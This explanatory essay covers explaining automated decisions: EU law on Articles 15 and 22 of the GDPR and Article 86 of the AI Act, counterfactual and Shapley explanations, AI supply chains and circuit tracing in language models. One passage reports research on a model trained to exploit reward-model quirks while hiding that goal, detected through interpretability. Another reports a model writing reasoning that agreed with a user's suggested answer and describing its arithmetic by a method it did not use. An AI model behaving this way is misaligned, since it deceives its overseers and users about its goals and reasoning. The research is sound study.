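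Member state governments negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU. The first compromise draft there dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the subject returned in recital 38 of a later draft, which referred to people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. Until those negotiations finish, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they did when the CJEU interpreted them.

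The Council's text includes a provision that could affect people who ask for explanations. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, an organization could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". The example given is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. CK does not fit this example, because she pursued one request for years after receiving no answer. A company that wanted to avoid answering might still argue that a request like hers was abusive.

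Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organization bases a decision that seriously affects someone on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. It includes cases where an official makes the final choice, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

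The duty under Article 86 falls on the organization that uses the system. A bank that buys its scores could therefore explain that a low score led to the refusal but be unable to explain the score. The SCHUFA ruling tried to solve this problem for the GDPR.

Lawmakers have also changed the AI Act's timetable. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that a deal reached on 7 May 2026 set fixed starting dates, including one for Article 26(11), which requires organizations to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption to 29 June. The main duties for credit scoring now start in December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it depends on whether a system is high-risk, and lawmakers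 also postponed the rules that determine this. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may have to argue about whether it applies yet.

### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

The CJEU's suggestion about a change in the data closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. With this kind of explanation, the company can keep its model secret and the customer doesn't need to understand it.

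An invented telephone company makes the idea easy to test. It scores applicants on two features:

Score = 70 + 2 × Y − (20 − 2 × Y) × L

Y is the number of full years a person has lived at her address, up to ten, and L is the number of late payments on her record in the past two years. The company accepts anyone with at least 50 points. The part in brackets is the number of points deducted for each late payment, which is 20 for someone who moved in last month and zero for someone who has lived at the same address for ten years.

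Mira has lived at her address for one year and has two late payments. Her score is 70 + 2 − 18 × 2 = 36, so the company refuses her.

With one late payment instead of two, she would have had 72 − 18 = 54 points and a contract. Four years at her address would also have given her 54 points, even with both late payments, but three years would have given her only 48. So the company can truthfully tell her either "you would have been accepted with one fewer late payment" or "you would have been accepted if you had lived at your address for four years".

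Wachter and her co-authors look for the nearest such change. Their method searches for an altered applicant with the lowest cost:

Cost = λ × (new score − target score)² + distance from the real applicant

A large λ forces the search to reach the target, and the distance term then keeps the altered applicant as close as possible to the real one. Years and late payments are different units, so the method divides each change by how much people typically differ on that feature, measured as the median distance from the feature's median.

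Suppose the typical difference between people across the country is four years at their address and one late payment. Mira's three extra years then count as 3/4 = 0.75 and the late payment as 1, so the address is the nearest change. If the company instead measures the spread among its own applicants, who are mostly young and typically differ by only two years at their address, the three years count as 1.5 and the late payment is nearest. Mira gets a different reason, even though her record and the model are the same, because somebody chose a different comparison group.

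Wachter and her co-authors recognize that one decision can have several counterfactuals and that a person may benefit from more than one. Giving Mira both counterfactuals would remove most of the difficulty here. But with 300 features there could be thousands, and the company would have to choose among them and might pick the ones that sound most reasonable.

A counterfactual can also leave out data the company used. If Mira hears only about the late payment, she will not learn that the company considered her address. The CJEU requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used in the decision, so the company would need to add at least a list of those data.

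### Sharing out the missing points

Another kind of explanation gives every feature a share of the result. The most common version uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. A program picks a comparison point, then changes its features one at a time to the applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because the order can matter, the program averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

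Mira could be compared with a customer who has lived at the same address for six years, has no late payments and scores 82, which is 46 points higher than Mira's score.

| Order of changes | Due to address | Due to late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Address first, then late payments | 82 → 72, or −10 | 72 → 36, or −36 |
| Late payments first, then address | 66 → 36, or −30 | 82 → 66, or −16 |
| Average | −20 | −26 |

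The two averages add up to the full 46 points, so the result is easy to present. The company could tell Mira that her late payments lowered her score by 26 points and her short time at the address lowered it by 20. Unlike a single counterfactual, this explanation covers all the data the company used.

The word "cost" is the weakness here, because the company's formula did not subtract 26 points from anything. The number is an average over two hypothetical ways of changing another customer's data into Mira's. It is debatable whether such an average describes the procedure "actually applied", and the CJEU did not discuss this method.

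The calculation also grows quickly as features are added. Two features need four scores, one for each combination of Mira's values and the other customer's. Smart Check's 15 features would need 32,768 scores, and for 300 features the number has 91 digits. For large models, explanation software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts suited to a particular type of model. The customer then receives an estimate from a second program with its own settings.

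### Explanations that disagree

The choice of comparison matters even when the calculation is exact. If the company compares Mira with a long-standing customer who has ten years at the address, one late payment and a score of 90, the address accounts for 45 of the missing points and the late payments for 9, which reverses the ranking.

Another method measures how fast the score changes with each feature at Mira's own values, then multiplies each rate by her value for that feature. One more year at her address would add 6 points and she has been there one year, so her address gets +6. One more late payment would subtract 18 points and she has two, so her late payments get −36.

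| Method | Address | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares, compared with six years and no late payments | −20 | −26 |
| Shapley shares, compared with ten years and one late payment | −45 | −9 |
| Rate of change times her own value | +6 | −36 |

All three rows are correct calculations from the same formula, but they differ on whether Mira's year at her address helped or harmed her. A customer would need to know the method and the comparison behind each row to make sense of it, so the explainer also needs explaining.

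In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They first asked data scientists what counts as disagreement between two explanations. They used the answers to build measures, such as whether two methods name the same most important features, rank them in the same order, and agree on which features raise the result. They then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets, covering tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. When data scientists were shown conflicting explanations and asked how they would settle the conflict, many relied on rules of thumb, such as a preference for a particular method.

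The study shows that experts have no agreed way to choose between the methods, which is a problem for a customer who has only one explanation and does not know that others exist. It does not show that one of the methods must be wrong, since Mira's three rows answer different questions. A person who knows which question she has can pick the right row, or find that none fits.

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove a more fundamental limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies to methods whose shares add up to the difference between the person's result and the average result, and whose shares for a sum of models equal the sums of the shares for each model. Shapley shares have both properties. If a model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as neural networks can, such methods may do no better than random guessing at telling how the model behaves for inputs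 close to a given person's.

In a simple example, two invented models score people only on monthly income, and the four incomes in the table are equally common.

| Monthly income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 30 | 80 |
| €1,500 | 40 | 40 |
| €2,000 | 55 | 30 |
| €2,500 | 75 | 50 |

Both models average 50 points. A woman who earns 1,500 euros scores 40 in both, so any method whose shares add up to the difference from the average must assign −10 points to her income. If she earned 500 euros more, model A would accept her and model B would give her an even lower score, but she cannot work out from the −10 which of these would happen.

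No sensible lender would design model B, and the theorems do not imply that attributions mislead people about every model. For a simple formula like the bank's, where more income always adds the same number of points, a person who knows the comparison can correctly tell from the attribution whether more income helps or hurts. The result matters most for flexible models, whose shape nobody has inspected and for which companies most want an explanation method. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model repeatedly to find it. Here a single run at 2,000 euros would answer the woman's question.

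A company can also manipulate explanations of either kind so that its model looks more acceptable than it is.

### What Mira can do with each explanation

Suppose one of Mira's late payments was recorded by mistake. She had withheld an instalment on a faulty telephone, and the shop later agreed that she was right. She would see the entry in a copy of her data, and learn from the counterfactual about late payments that the refusal depended on this entry alone. She can ask the company to correct it and score her again.

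The Shapley shares might have discouraged her from seeking the correction. They attribute 26 points to two late payments, so she might assume that removing one would add 13 and bring her to 49, one point short. In fact the correction brings her to 54. The mistake would be natural, since nothing in the table of shares indicates that she can't predict the effect of removing one late payment by halving the share for both.

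If both entries are correct, Mira can still wait. The company counts only the past two years, so if her older late payment was 20 months ago, it will drop out in four months and she can reapply. The counterfactual about her address is equally true, but following it would mean staying where she is for three more years. A person looking for practical advice needs the change that is easiest for her, which may not be the smallest one as the company measures it. Both pieces of advice assume that the company will still be using the same model when she reapplies, but it may have retrained the model by then, as Rotterdam did with its own model every year.

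Lyons and colleagues describe a tool that produces a "flipset", a list of changes a person could make to reverse a model's decision. The list excludes anything the person cannot change. This is sensible for someone who wants a contract, but it can leave out information she would need to challenge the rule. The Vienna expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the credit company might have used about CK. If it had turned out that CK would have got her contract as a man, she could not have acted on that as a customer, but she could have taken it to court as evidence of discrimination.

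Mira might also object to the rule itself. A neighbour with ten years at the same address and the same two late payments would score 90, while she scores 36. The rule may be unfair to students, migrants and others who have moved recently. She cannot see this unfairness in her counterfactuals or Shapley shares, because both describe her own case. She would have to see the formula, which here is short enough to read, or compare results for many people, as the auditors did in Rotterdam. An individual is unlikely to be able to collect those results, but a data protection authority can demand the information it needs for its work.

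Some legal limits on scoring are also hard to enforce without knowing the inputs. The German law at issue in the SCHUFA case prohibited using a score to decide on a contract if the company had calculated it only from address data. The German court seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR. A person who wanted to rely on it would first have to find out whether anything else went into her score. A list of the data used would be enough for that, and would help her more than any calculation of how much each item mattered.

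The GDPR gives Mira the right to contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues report that official guidance points to an internal review by the organization that made the decision, but doesn't specify how the review should work. If an employee handles her complaint by entering the same two numbers into the same formula, the result will be 36 again.

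## Language models: components found inside and what they leave unexplained

Mira's telephone company could at least rerun its own formula, but some organizations now sort people with software that relies on another company's model. Suppose a city housing office buys a program to sort letters asking for emergency help with rent. The program marks each letter "urgent", which gets the tenant an appointment within days, or "routine", which means a wait of two months. The vendor has no model of its own, so its program adds a page of instructions to the letter and sends both over the internet to a third company's language model, which returns one of the two words.

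Nora's landlord has taken her to court, and the program an office uses to sort letters marks hers "routine". When she asks why, the office can show her only that label. The vendor can show her the instructions given to the model, if it is willing. Neither the office nor the vendor has the model's weights, and the company that has them never learned that its model was being used to sort tenants.

### What each company in the chain can see

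*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes arrangements like this one, in which several organizations produce a result together while each keeps control of its own part. Its examples include university exam-supervision software that repackaged Amazon's face recognition and a copywriting program that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a member of the chain cannot see. An organization usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. A model company's customers typically cannot inspect the model and often do not know how the company trained and tested it. The company may not know what its customers use the model for. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues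 conclude that in many cases nobody in the chain can do one reliably.

A fault can also arise between two products that each work well alone. Suppose the housing office scans handwritten letters with a fourth company's software, which gets 99 words in 100 right but drops the "not" from Nora's sentence "I have not found anywhere else to live". The language model then correctly sorts the altered text, not what Nora wrote. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites such interactions as one reason the organization using a system may never hear of a risk. A supplier may also be unaware of a risk it created, or keep quiet about it for commercial reasons. The paper argues for dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

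Data protection law may divide responsibility differently. Cobbe and colleagues expect the customer, here the housing office, to count as the party mainly responsible, and the model company may count as a processor that follows the customer's instructions. In practice, the model company usually writes the contract and decides how the model works. European judges look at the facts as well as the contract, but someone has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

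Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how companies sell cloud services and do not measure how much customers can see. Evidence on this is still limited, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes documentation of who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

### From a city's own model to a rented one

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people write. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn their rules, but experts can inspect only those of glass-box systems. General-purpose systems, such as language models, are black boxes that a developer trains on broad material and others adapt to their own tasks. Agentic systems also carry out a series of actions.

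By these definitions, Amsterdam's Smart Check was a glass box and Rotterdam's 500 trees were probably a black box. But Rotterdam had its model file and could give it to reporters, whereas Nora's housing office has no such file. Rystrøm and colleagues call this change externalisation. It makes a model easy to adopt, because the office needs no engineers to train one, but the office may be tempted to rely on the model company's general test results instead of testing the model on the office's own letters. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside companies' models, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

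Externalisation is partly a choice, because some developers publish their models' weights. If the office ran such a model on its own computers, it could keep the exact version that sorted Nora's letter and test it again later. A rented model may have changed by the time she complains. Even with its own copy, the office would probably lack the training data, and none of its staff could interpret the model's billions of weights.

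An agentic version of the program would be even harder to review. It might look up the court date, write to the landlord and update Nora's file before anyone read the mark on her letter. Rystrøm and colleagues think such systems need supervision while they run, because tracing a result to one decision afterwards is difficult.

### Why a single neuron is hard to read

Suppose the model company now gives an expert everything, including the weights and the right to alter the model. A language model reads text as tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. Its two main types of layer are attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Each MLP does this with a large collection of neurons, units like those Burrell printed as pictures. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs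 for a given token.

The expert could collect the passages that activate one neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Often they have nothing in common, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. They call this superposition.

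A miniature model with two neurons and three concepts illustrates the difficulty.

| Concept in the letter | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 0 |
| Eviction | 0 | 1 |
| Illness | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 is active for rent and for illness, so neither word alone describes it. If both neurons have an activation of 0.7, the letter might be about illness, or partly about rent and partly about eviction.

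### Rebuilding the activity from fewer parts

To separate the concepts, researchers assume that only a few of them matter at any one moment. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the neurons' activations from a long list of patterns, using as few patterns as possible each time. They call these patterns features, although the bank's features were inputs such as income, and these are patterns inside a network. A transcoder is a similar network that takes what goes into an MLP layer and rebuilds what comes out, so it can stand in for the layer. Researchers train both by lowering a cost:

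Cost = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty grows with the number of active features, and λ sets how much each one adds to the loss, as it did for each extra rule in CORELS.

In the miniature model, suppose the penalty is exactly 1 for each active feature and λ is 0.1. The illness feature alone rebuilds the two activations of 0.7 perfectly, with a loss of 0.1. The rent and eviction features together also rebuild them perfectly, but with a loss of 0.2. Using no feature gives a loss of 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Training therefore favours the illness feature. If the researchers raise λ to 1, the illness feature gives a loss of 1 and using no feature still gives 0.98, so the solution with the lowest loss leaves out the letter's content altogether.

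The letter may have been about rent and eviction, but the method selects illness only because it is the shorter description. The features therefore partly reflect the researchers' preference for short descriptions. This preference has worked fairly well, since many of the features correspond to things a person can name.

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that builds on such features. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the rebuilt MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active for any one token.

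### A medical question, step by step

Circuit tracing works on one piece of text at a time. The researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features. They then add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these additions, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for that text.

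Because the researchers hold the attention patterns and some other quantities fixed, the features affect one another by addition. If a feature with an activation of 2 has a connection of strength 0.6 to a second feature, it adds 1.2 to the second feature's input. An attribution graph shows every such contribution as an arrow. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then group related features by hand.

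The published example closest to a decision about a person is in the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a note about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom to ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

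The traced steps were these:

1. The words of the note activated features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver results.
2. These features activated others for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that the note did not mention. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
3. Features for a rival explanation, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active.
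4. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including problems with vision and protein in the urine.
5. The features for vision problems raised the probability of the answer the model gave. Protein in the urine was its other likely answer.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival condition. The experiment resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the researchers changed a step inside the model instead of a fact about the patient.

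In a simpler experiment, the model had to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its answer, Austin, depended partly on features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed these and activated features for California, collected from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features represented the state, because a researcher who understood the graph could have predicted the new answer. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the route through Texas.

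Burrell's pictures of hidden units could not support predictions like these. Lindsey and colleagues found internal steps in a commercial model that its answers alone did not reveal, but they present the medical note as a textbook case and warn against trusting such a model without a doctor. Their graph was less clear for another patient, a man with tiredness, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a heart attack and related conditions contributed to this answer, although none of the symptoms in the note activated them strongly.

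### What the graphs do not explain

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model did.

The features do not reproduce all of the original activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The corrections that fill this gap appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace them back further. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, with its letters scrambled, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The model refused the request, but the graph did not show what in the text had led to the refusal.

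The corrections also hide how much the replacement differs from the original. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The researchers left out easy cases, where the original was more than 80 per cent confident, and cases it got wrong, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text as a whole.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining how they form. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the label "(b)". It didn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other years, because attention carried out that step. The researchers later found three features by hand that seemed to mark correct answers, but they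 could only guess at the full mechanism. The housing program also has the model choose between options, so a graph of Nora's case could easily have the same gap.

Nora's question is also about why the model did not answer "urgent". The reason may be a feature that stayed inactive, but the graphs normally include only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. He is not a known athlete, and the model declined to answer. Features for being unable to answer appear to be active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. They discovered this by comparing texts about the two men. An expert could similarly compare Nora's letter with one that the program marked "urgent", but would first have to find a suitable letter.

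Even when the replacement model exactly reproduces the original's output for a text, it may work differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so explanations of long chains of steps are less reliable than explanations of short ones.

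The experiments that confirm a graph are also less strict than they sound. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try the change at several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. Some changes worked only at several times the features' normal strength. Swapping Texas for California is still convincing, because few accidental changes would produce the right capital. Suppressing a feature and finding that an answer becomes less likely is weaker evidence.

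Tracing is also slow. When it works, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph. If the housing office refused 1,000 tenants a year and an expert spent an hour and a half on each case, the work would take 1,500 hours. At the researchers' success rate, it would give insight into about 250 refusals. The number might be lower, since letters are longer than most of the example texts and longer texts produce larger graphs.

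### Opening the features in turn

Even a feature with a clear name may be divided into several by a larger transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve texts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. Features in larger transcoders tended to be active in fewer of the texts. As a hypothetical example, one feature might represent "during" before a war and another "during" before a meal.

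A general feature can also omit cases that have their own, more specific features. For example, researchers have described features for American cities that exclude New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who switched off an "American cities" feature to test whether it affected housing decisions would miss letters from those two cities. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the model's activity. Researchers choose the transcoder's size, so they also influence which concepts they find. They group split features by hand, which is reasonable when the differences do not matter to the question, but it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

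Researchers also have to name the features. People can't read examples for each of 30 million features, so researchers have a language model suggest labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also used language models to measure how interpretable their features were. One opaque model is then describing parts of another, and a person who doubts a label has to go back to the texts that activate the feature.

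People make mistakes with labels too. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. The team had first taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but running every sum showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The first label was too broad, because sums such as 12 + 13 also end in 5. Nobody can test a feature on every possible letter to a housing office, and one labelled "eviction" might really respond to the formal language of lawyers.

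There may also be more than one account of how the features work together. Suppose a program sends a file to a specialist if exactly one of two documents is missing. It could check whether at least one is missing and then exclude files that lack both. Or it could check separately for files missing only the first document and files missing only the second. Both methods produce the same table of inputs and outputs.

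| First document | Second document | Send to a specialist? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | No |
| Missing | Present | Yes |
| Present | Missing | Yes |
| Missing | Missing | No |

No test of inputs and outputs can tell the two methods apart. An expert who could switch off parts of the program might be able to, because only the first method has a part that detects files lacking both documents. With that part switched off, the program would send those files to the specialist.

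Researchers' account of how a language model produces an answer can depend on the tool they use. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path in which features for Copenhagen kept activating one another, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Their cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps into features in the first layer, so the graph no longer showed the reinforcement. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the researchers acknowledge that it would be unfaithful if the original model does contain that reinforcement.

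These difficulties give some support to the downward version of the black-box claim, that opening a model reveals further opaque parts, although those parts are not quite as opaque as the weights. A researcher can test a doubtful label on new texts and change a feature to see what happens. Much remains opaque, but someone with the weights, time and skill can make it less so. The *circuit-tracer* tool, available on PyPI, a public site for Python programs, lets others build such graphs for models that already have transcoders, though these graphs also contain error nodes. The tool has to run the model itself, so it would not help a housing office that can only send text to another company's servers.

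### Looking for a hidden preference

An auditor might use these methods to look for a preference that the model does not reveal when asked about it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also discouraged the model from mentioning its goal of exploiting these quirks.

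A feature connected with these quirks was active in all 100 short test conversations, whatever their subject. When the researchers suppressed it and several related features, the probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. A comparable finding for the housing office might be a feature for foreign names that was active on many letters and lowered the probability of "urgent".

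The researchers knew what the training had put into this model, whereas an auditor of the housing program would not know what to look for. If the auditor found nothing, that would be weak evidence that nothing was hidden. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden preference, and the method detects it in 5 of them without raising false alarms. Of the 95 models that pass, 15 still have the preference, so the chance that a passing model has it is about 16 per cent, down only slightly from 20. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that a clean result from their method should reassure people only modestly.

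### Asking the model to explain itself

The office could get a reason more easily by changing the vendor's instructions to ask the model to explain its choice. The model would probably return a fluent paragraph that the office could send to Nora. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the basis of the decision, and that officials may believe them because they are persuasive.

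For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel routes. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it presumably appeared often in the model's training texts. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to write explanations by imitating those texts, but learns to calculate in a different way.

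This mistake is harmless because the answer is right. In another test, the model had to solve a problem using the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. The researchers told it that a person had already calculated a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which would give 4. Its written steps looked like a calculation that happened to agree with the person. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps changed to match them. In an easier problem that required a square root the model could find, it reached the correct result whatever answer they suggested.

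A model's written reasoning can therefore suggest what to test, but cannot by itself establish why the model gave its answer. In Nora's case, a caseworker might have added "probably routine" to her file before the program read it. If the model then wrote that her letter lacked evidence of urgency, the vendor could delete the remark and run the program again. If the answer changed to "urgent", that would show the remark had influenced the model, even though its written reason didn't mention it. The vendor could run this test without access to the weights, but only if someone thought to try it.

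### A reason Nora could use

A full attribution graph would be no use to Nora, and a company that sent her one would hardly meet the CJEU's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation. A diagram with a few labelled boxes would be shorter, but researchers would have chosen the labels, grouped the features and left out most of the graph, and the error nodes would still be unexplained. The company would find it difficult to defend such a diagram as a description of the procedure it "actually applied".

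She would get more from a counterfactual explanation, such as "the program would have marked the letter urgent if it had given the date of the hearing". Checking this only takes a second run with the date added. Tracing could first suggest which of the many possible changes to try. If the graph for her letter contained strong features for legal language and none for deadlines, an expert might think of adding the date. Lindsey and colleagues also think their method is mainly useful for finding hypotheses, which researchers can sometimes test with simpler tools.

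Unlike the bank's formula, the second run can involve chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and programs often pick one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the model gives "routine" 56 per cent and "urgent" 44 per cent for Nora's letter. If the program picks at random, she might have got her appointment by sending the same letter on another day, and chance is part of the reason for the refusal. The vendor can avoid this by always taking the more probable word. It could also tell the office how close the choice was, so that a person reads the letters with probabilities near 50 per cent.

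As in Rotterdam, the office would also need the version of the model that made the decision, the vendor's instructions, and the exact text the scanner passed on. A contract could require the vendor to record all of these, if the model company keeps old versions available. The record would also show the missing "not", which nobody could find by studying the model's features.

A housing officer can also read the letter herself in a few minutes, without knowing anything about the model. She might decide that a court case makes it urgent, or that it can wait because the hearing is three months away. Her reason would not explain the model's answer, but Nora could reply to it, for instance by pointing out that the hearing is next week.

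## How far must one look? Four general answers

A housing officer can decide Nora's case by reading her letter, without looking at the language model. But someone who wants to know whether the model treats tenants fairly has to look inside it, and whatever she opens will have parts of its own. If this never ends, opening systems may be pointless. Philosophers call this kind of worry a regress, because each answer raises the same question again.

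### The regress argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person understands a system only if she understands all of its parts.
2. Every part has parts of its own that are opaque to her.
3. Therefore, no opening gives her an understanding of the system.

The conclusion follows because each part is itself a small system. If a part contains something opaque, by the first premise she does not understand that part, and so does not understand the whole.

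Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply similar reasoning to software that explains other software. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to classify skin cancers, and a second program explains each result by the mole's size, shape and colour. A doctor who believes the explanation is trusting the second program, which may leave out important variables. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the opacity has only moved from the first program to the second.

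That conclusion combines two problems. The doctor may be unable to read the second program, or she may not know whether it matches the first. If the second program is a short list of rules, she can read it. To see how well it matches, the hospital can run both programs on 1,000 pictures and count the disagreements. As Rudin warned, two programs can agree on results but use different features. The hospital can test for this too, for example by changing only the colour of a mole. Neither test requires a third program to explain the second.

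The first premise is too strong, because people often need to know only what a part does. The loan applicant in the first section can understand "approve at 60 or more" without knowing how a chip compares two numbers. Programmers constantly rely on information hiding, which Durán and Jongsma describe as the practice of setting aside the details of a lower level. For instance, someone who designs a screen for blood test results can ignore how the computer stores each value.

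Sometimes a hidden detail does matter. Suppose the bank's program stores the bureau score in a space that holds only the numbers 0 to 255, then starts again at 0. The applicant's 400 becomes 144, and her total drops from 53 to 27.4. An engineer could discover this by entering known scores and checking the totals, without examining the chip. A better premise would be that a person has to know what each part does and have good reason to believe that it does so.

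The second premise is easier to accept, since anyone can go on to ask what the chip is made of. But a part bears on a question only if a realistic difference in it would change the answer. The applicant was seven points short. A mistake of one year in her job record would change her score by only two points, so it cannot explain the refusal. A mistake of 70 points in her bureau score could explain it, so she has to investigate that score. She can ignore the quarry that supplied the stone for the bank's head office, although Latour's game of tracing every part would eventually lead there.

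A real system has finitely many parts that matter in this way. The search often ends at a fact, such as the withheld instalment, or at somebody's decision, such as the cut-off of 60. But the search can be very long, and the next part may belong to a company that refuses to open it. So the argument does not prove that opening a system is useless, but people still have to decide where to stop.

### Looking at the whole arrangement

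Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, suggest that people who ask to look inside the black box may be asking for too little. They trace the ideal of transparency back to philosophers' search for truth and activists' demands for open government, and describe ten limits to applying it to algorithms. Seeing a system does not always mean knowing how it works or being able to govern it, as two earlier cases show. Burrell could see every weight in her digit network without knowing what the hidden units did. The loan applicant learned that a disputed instalment had lowered her score, but could not get anyone to correct it.

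In *Opening Black Boxes is Not Enough* (2017), the media scholar Tobias Matzner asks what kinds of people a system creates. He starts from Foucault's history of prisons. A court punished a convict for one act, but prisons also collected information about his upbringing, psychology and social position, and compared it with other prisoners' records. Officials came to recognize a new type of person, the "delinquent", who was a criminal even before committing a crime. Matzner thinks surveillance software similarly creates "suspects" by treating a pattern in someone's data as a sign of danger. For example, some American police forces have used software that gives officers a person's threat score before they arrive at an emergency call. The score draws on arrest reports, property records and social media posts, many of which have nothing to do with crime.

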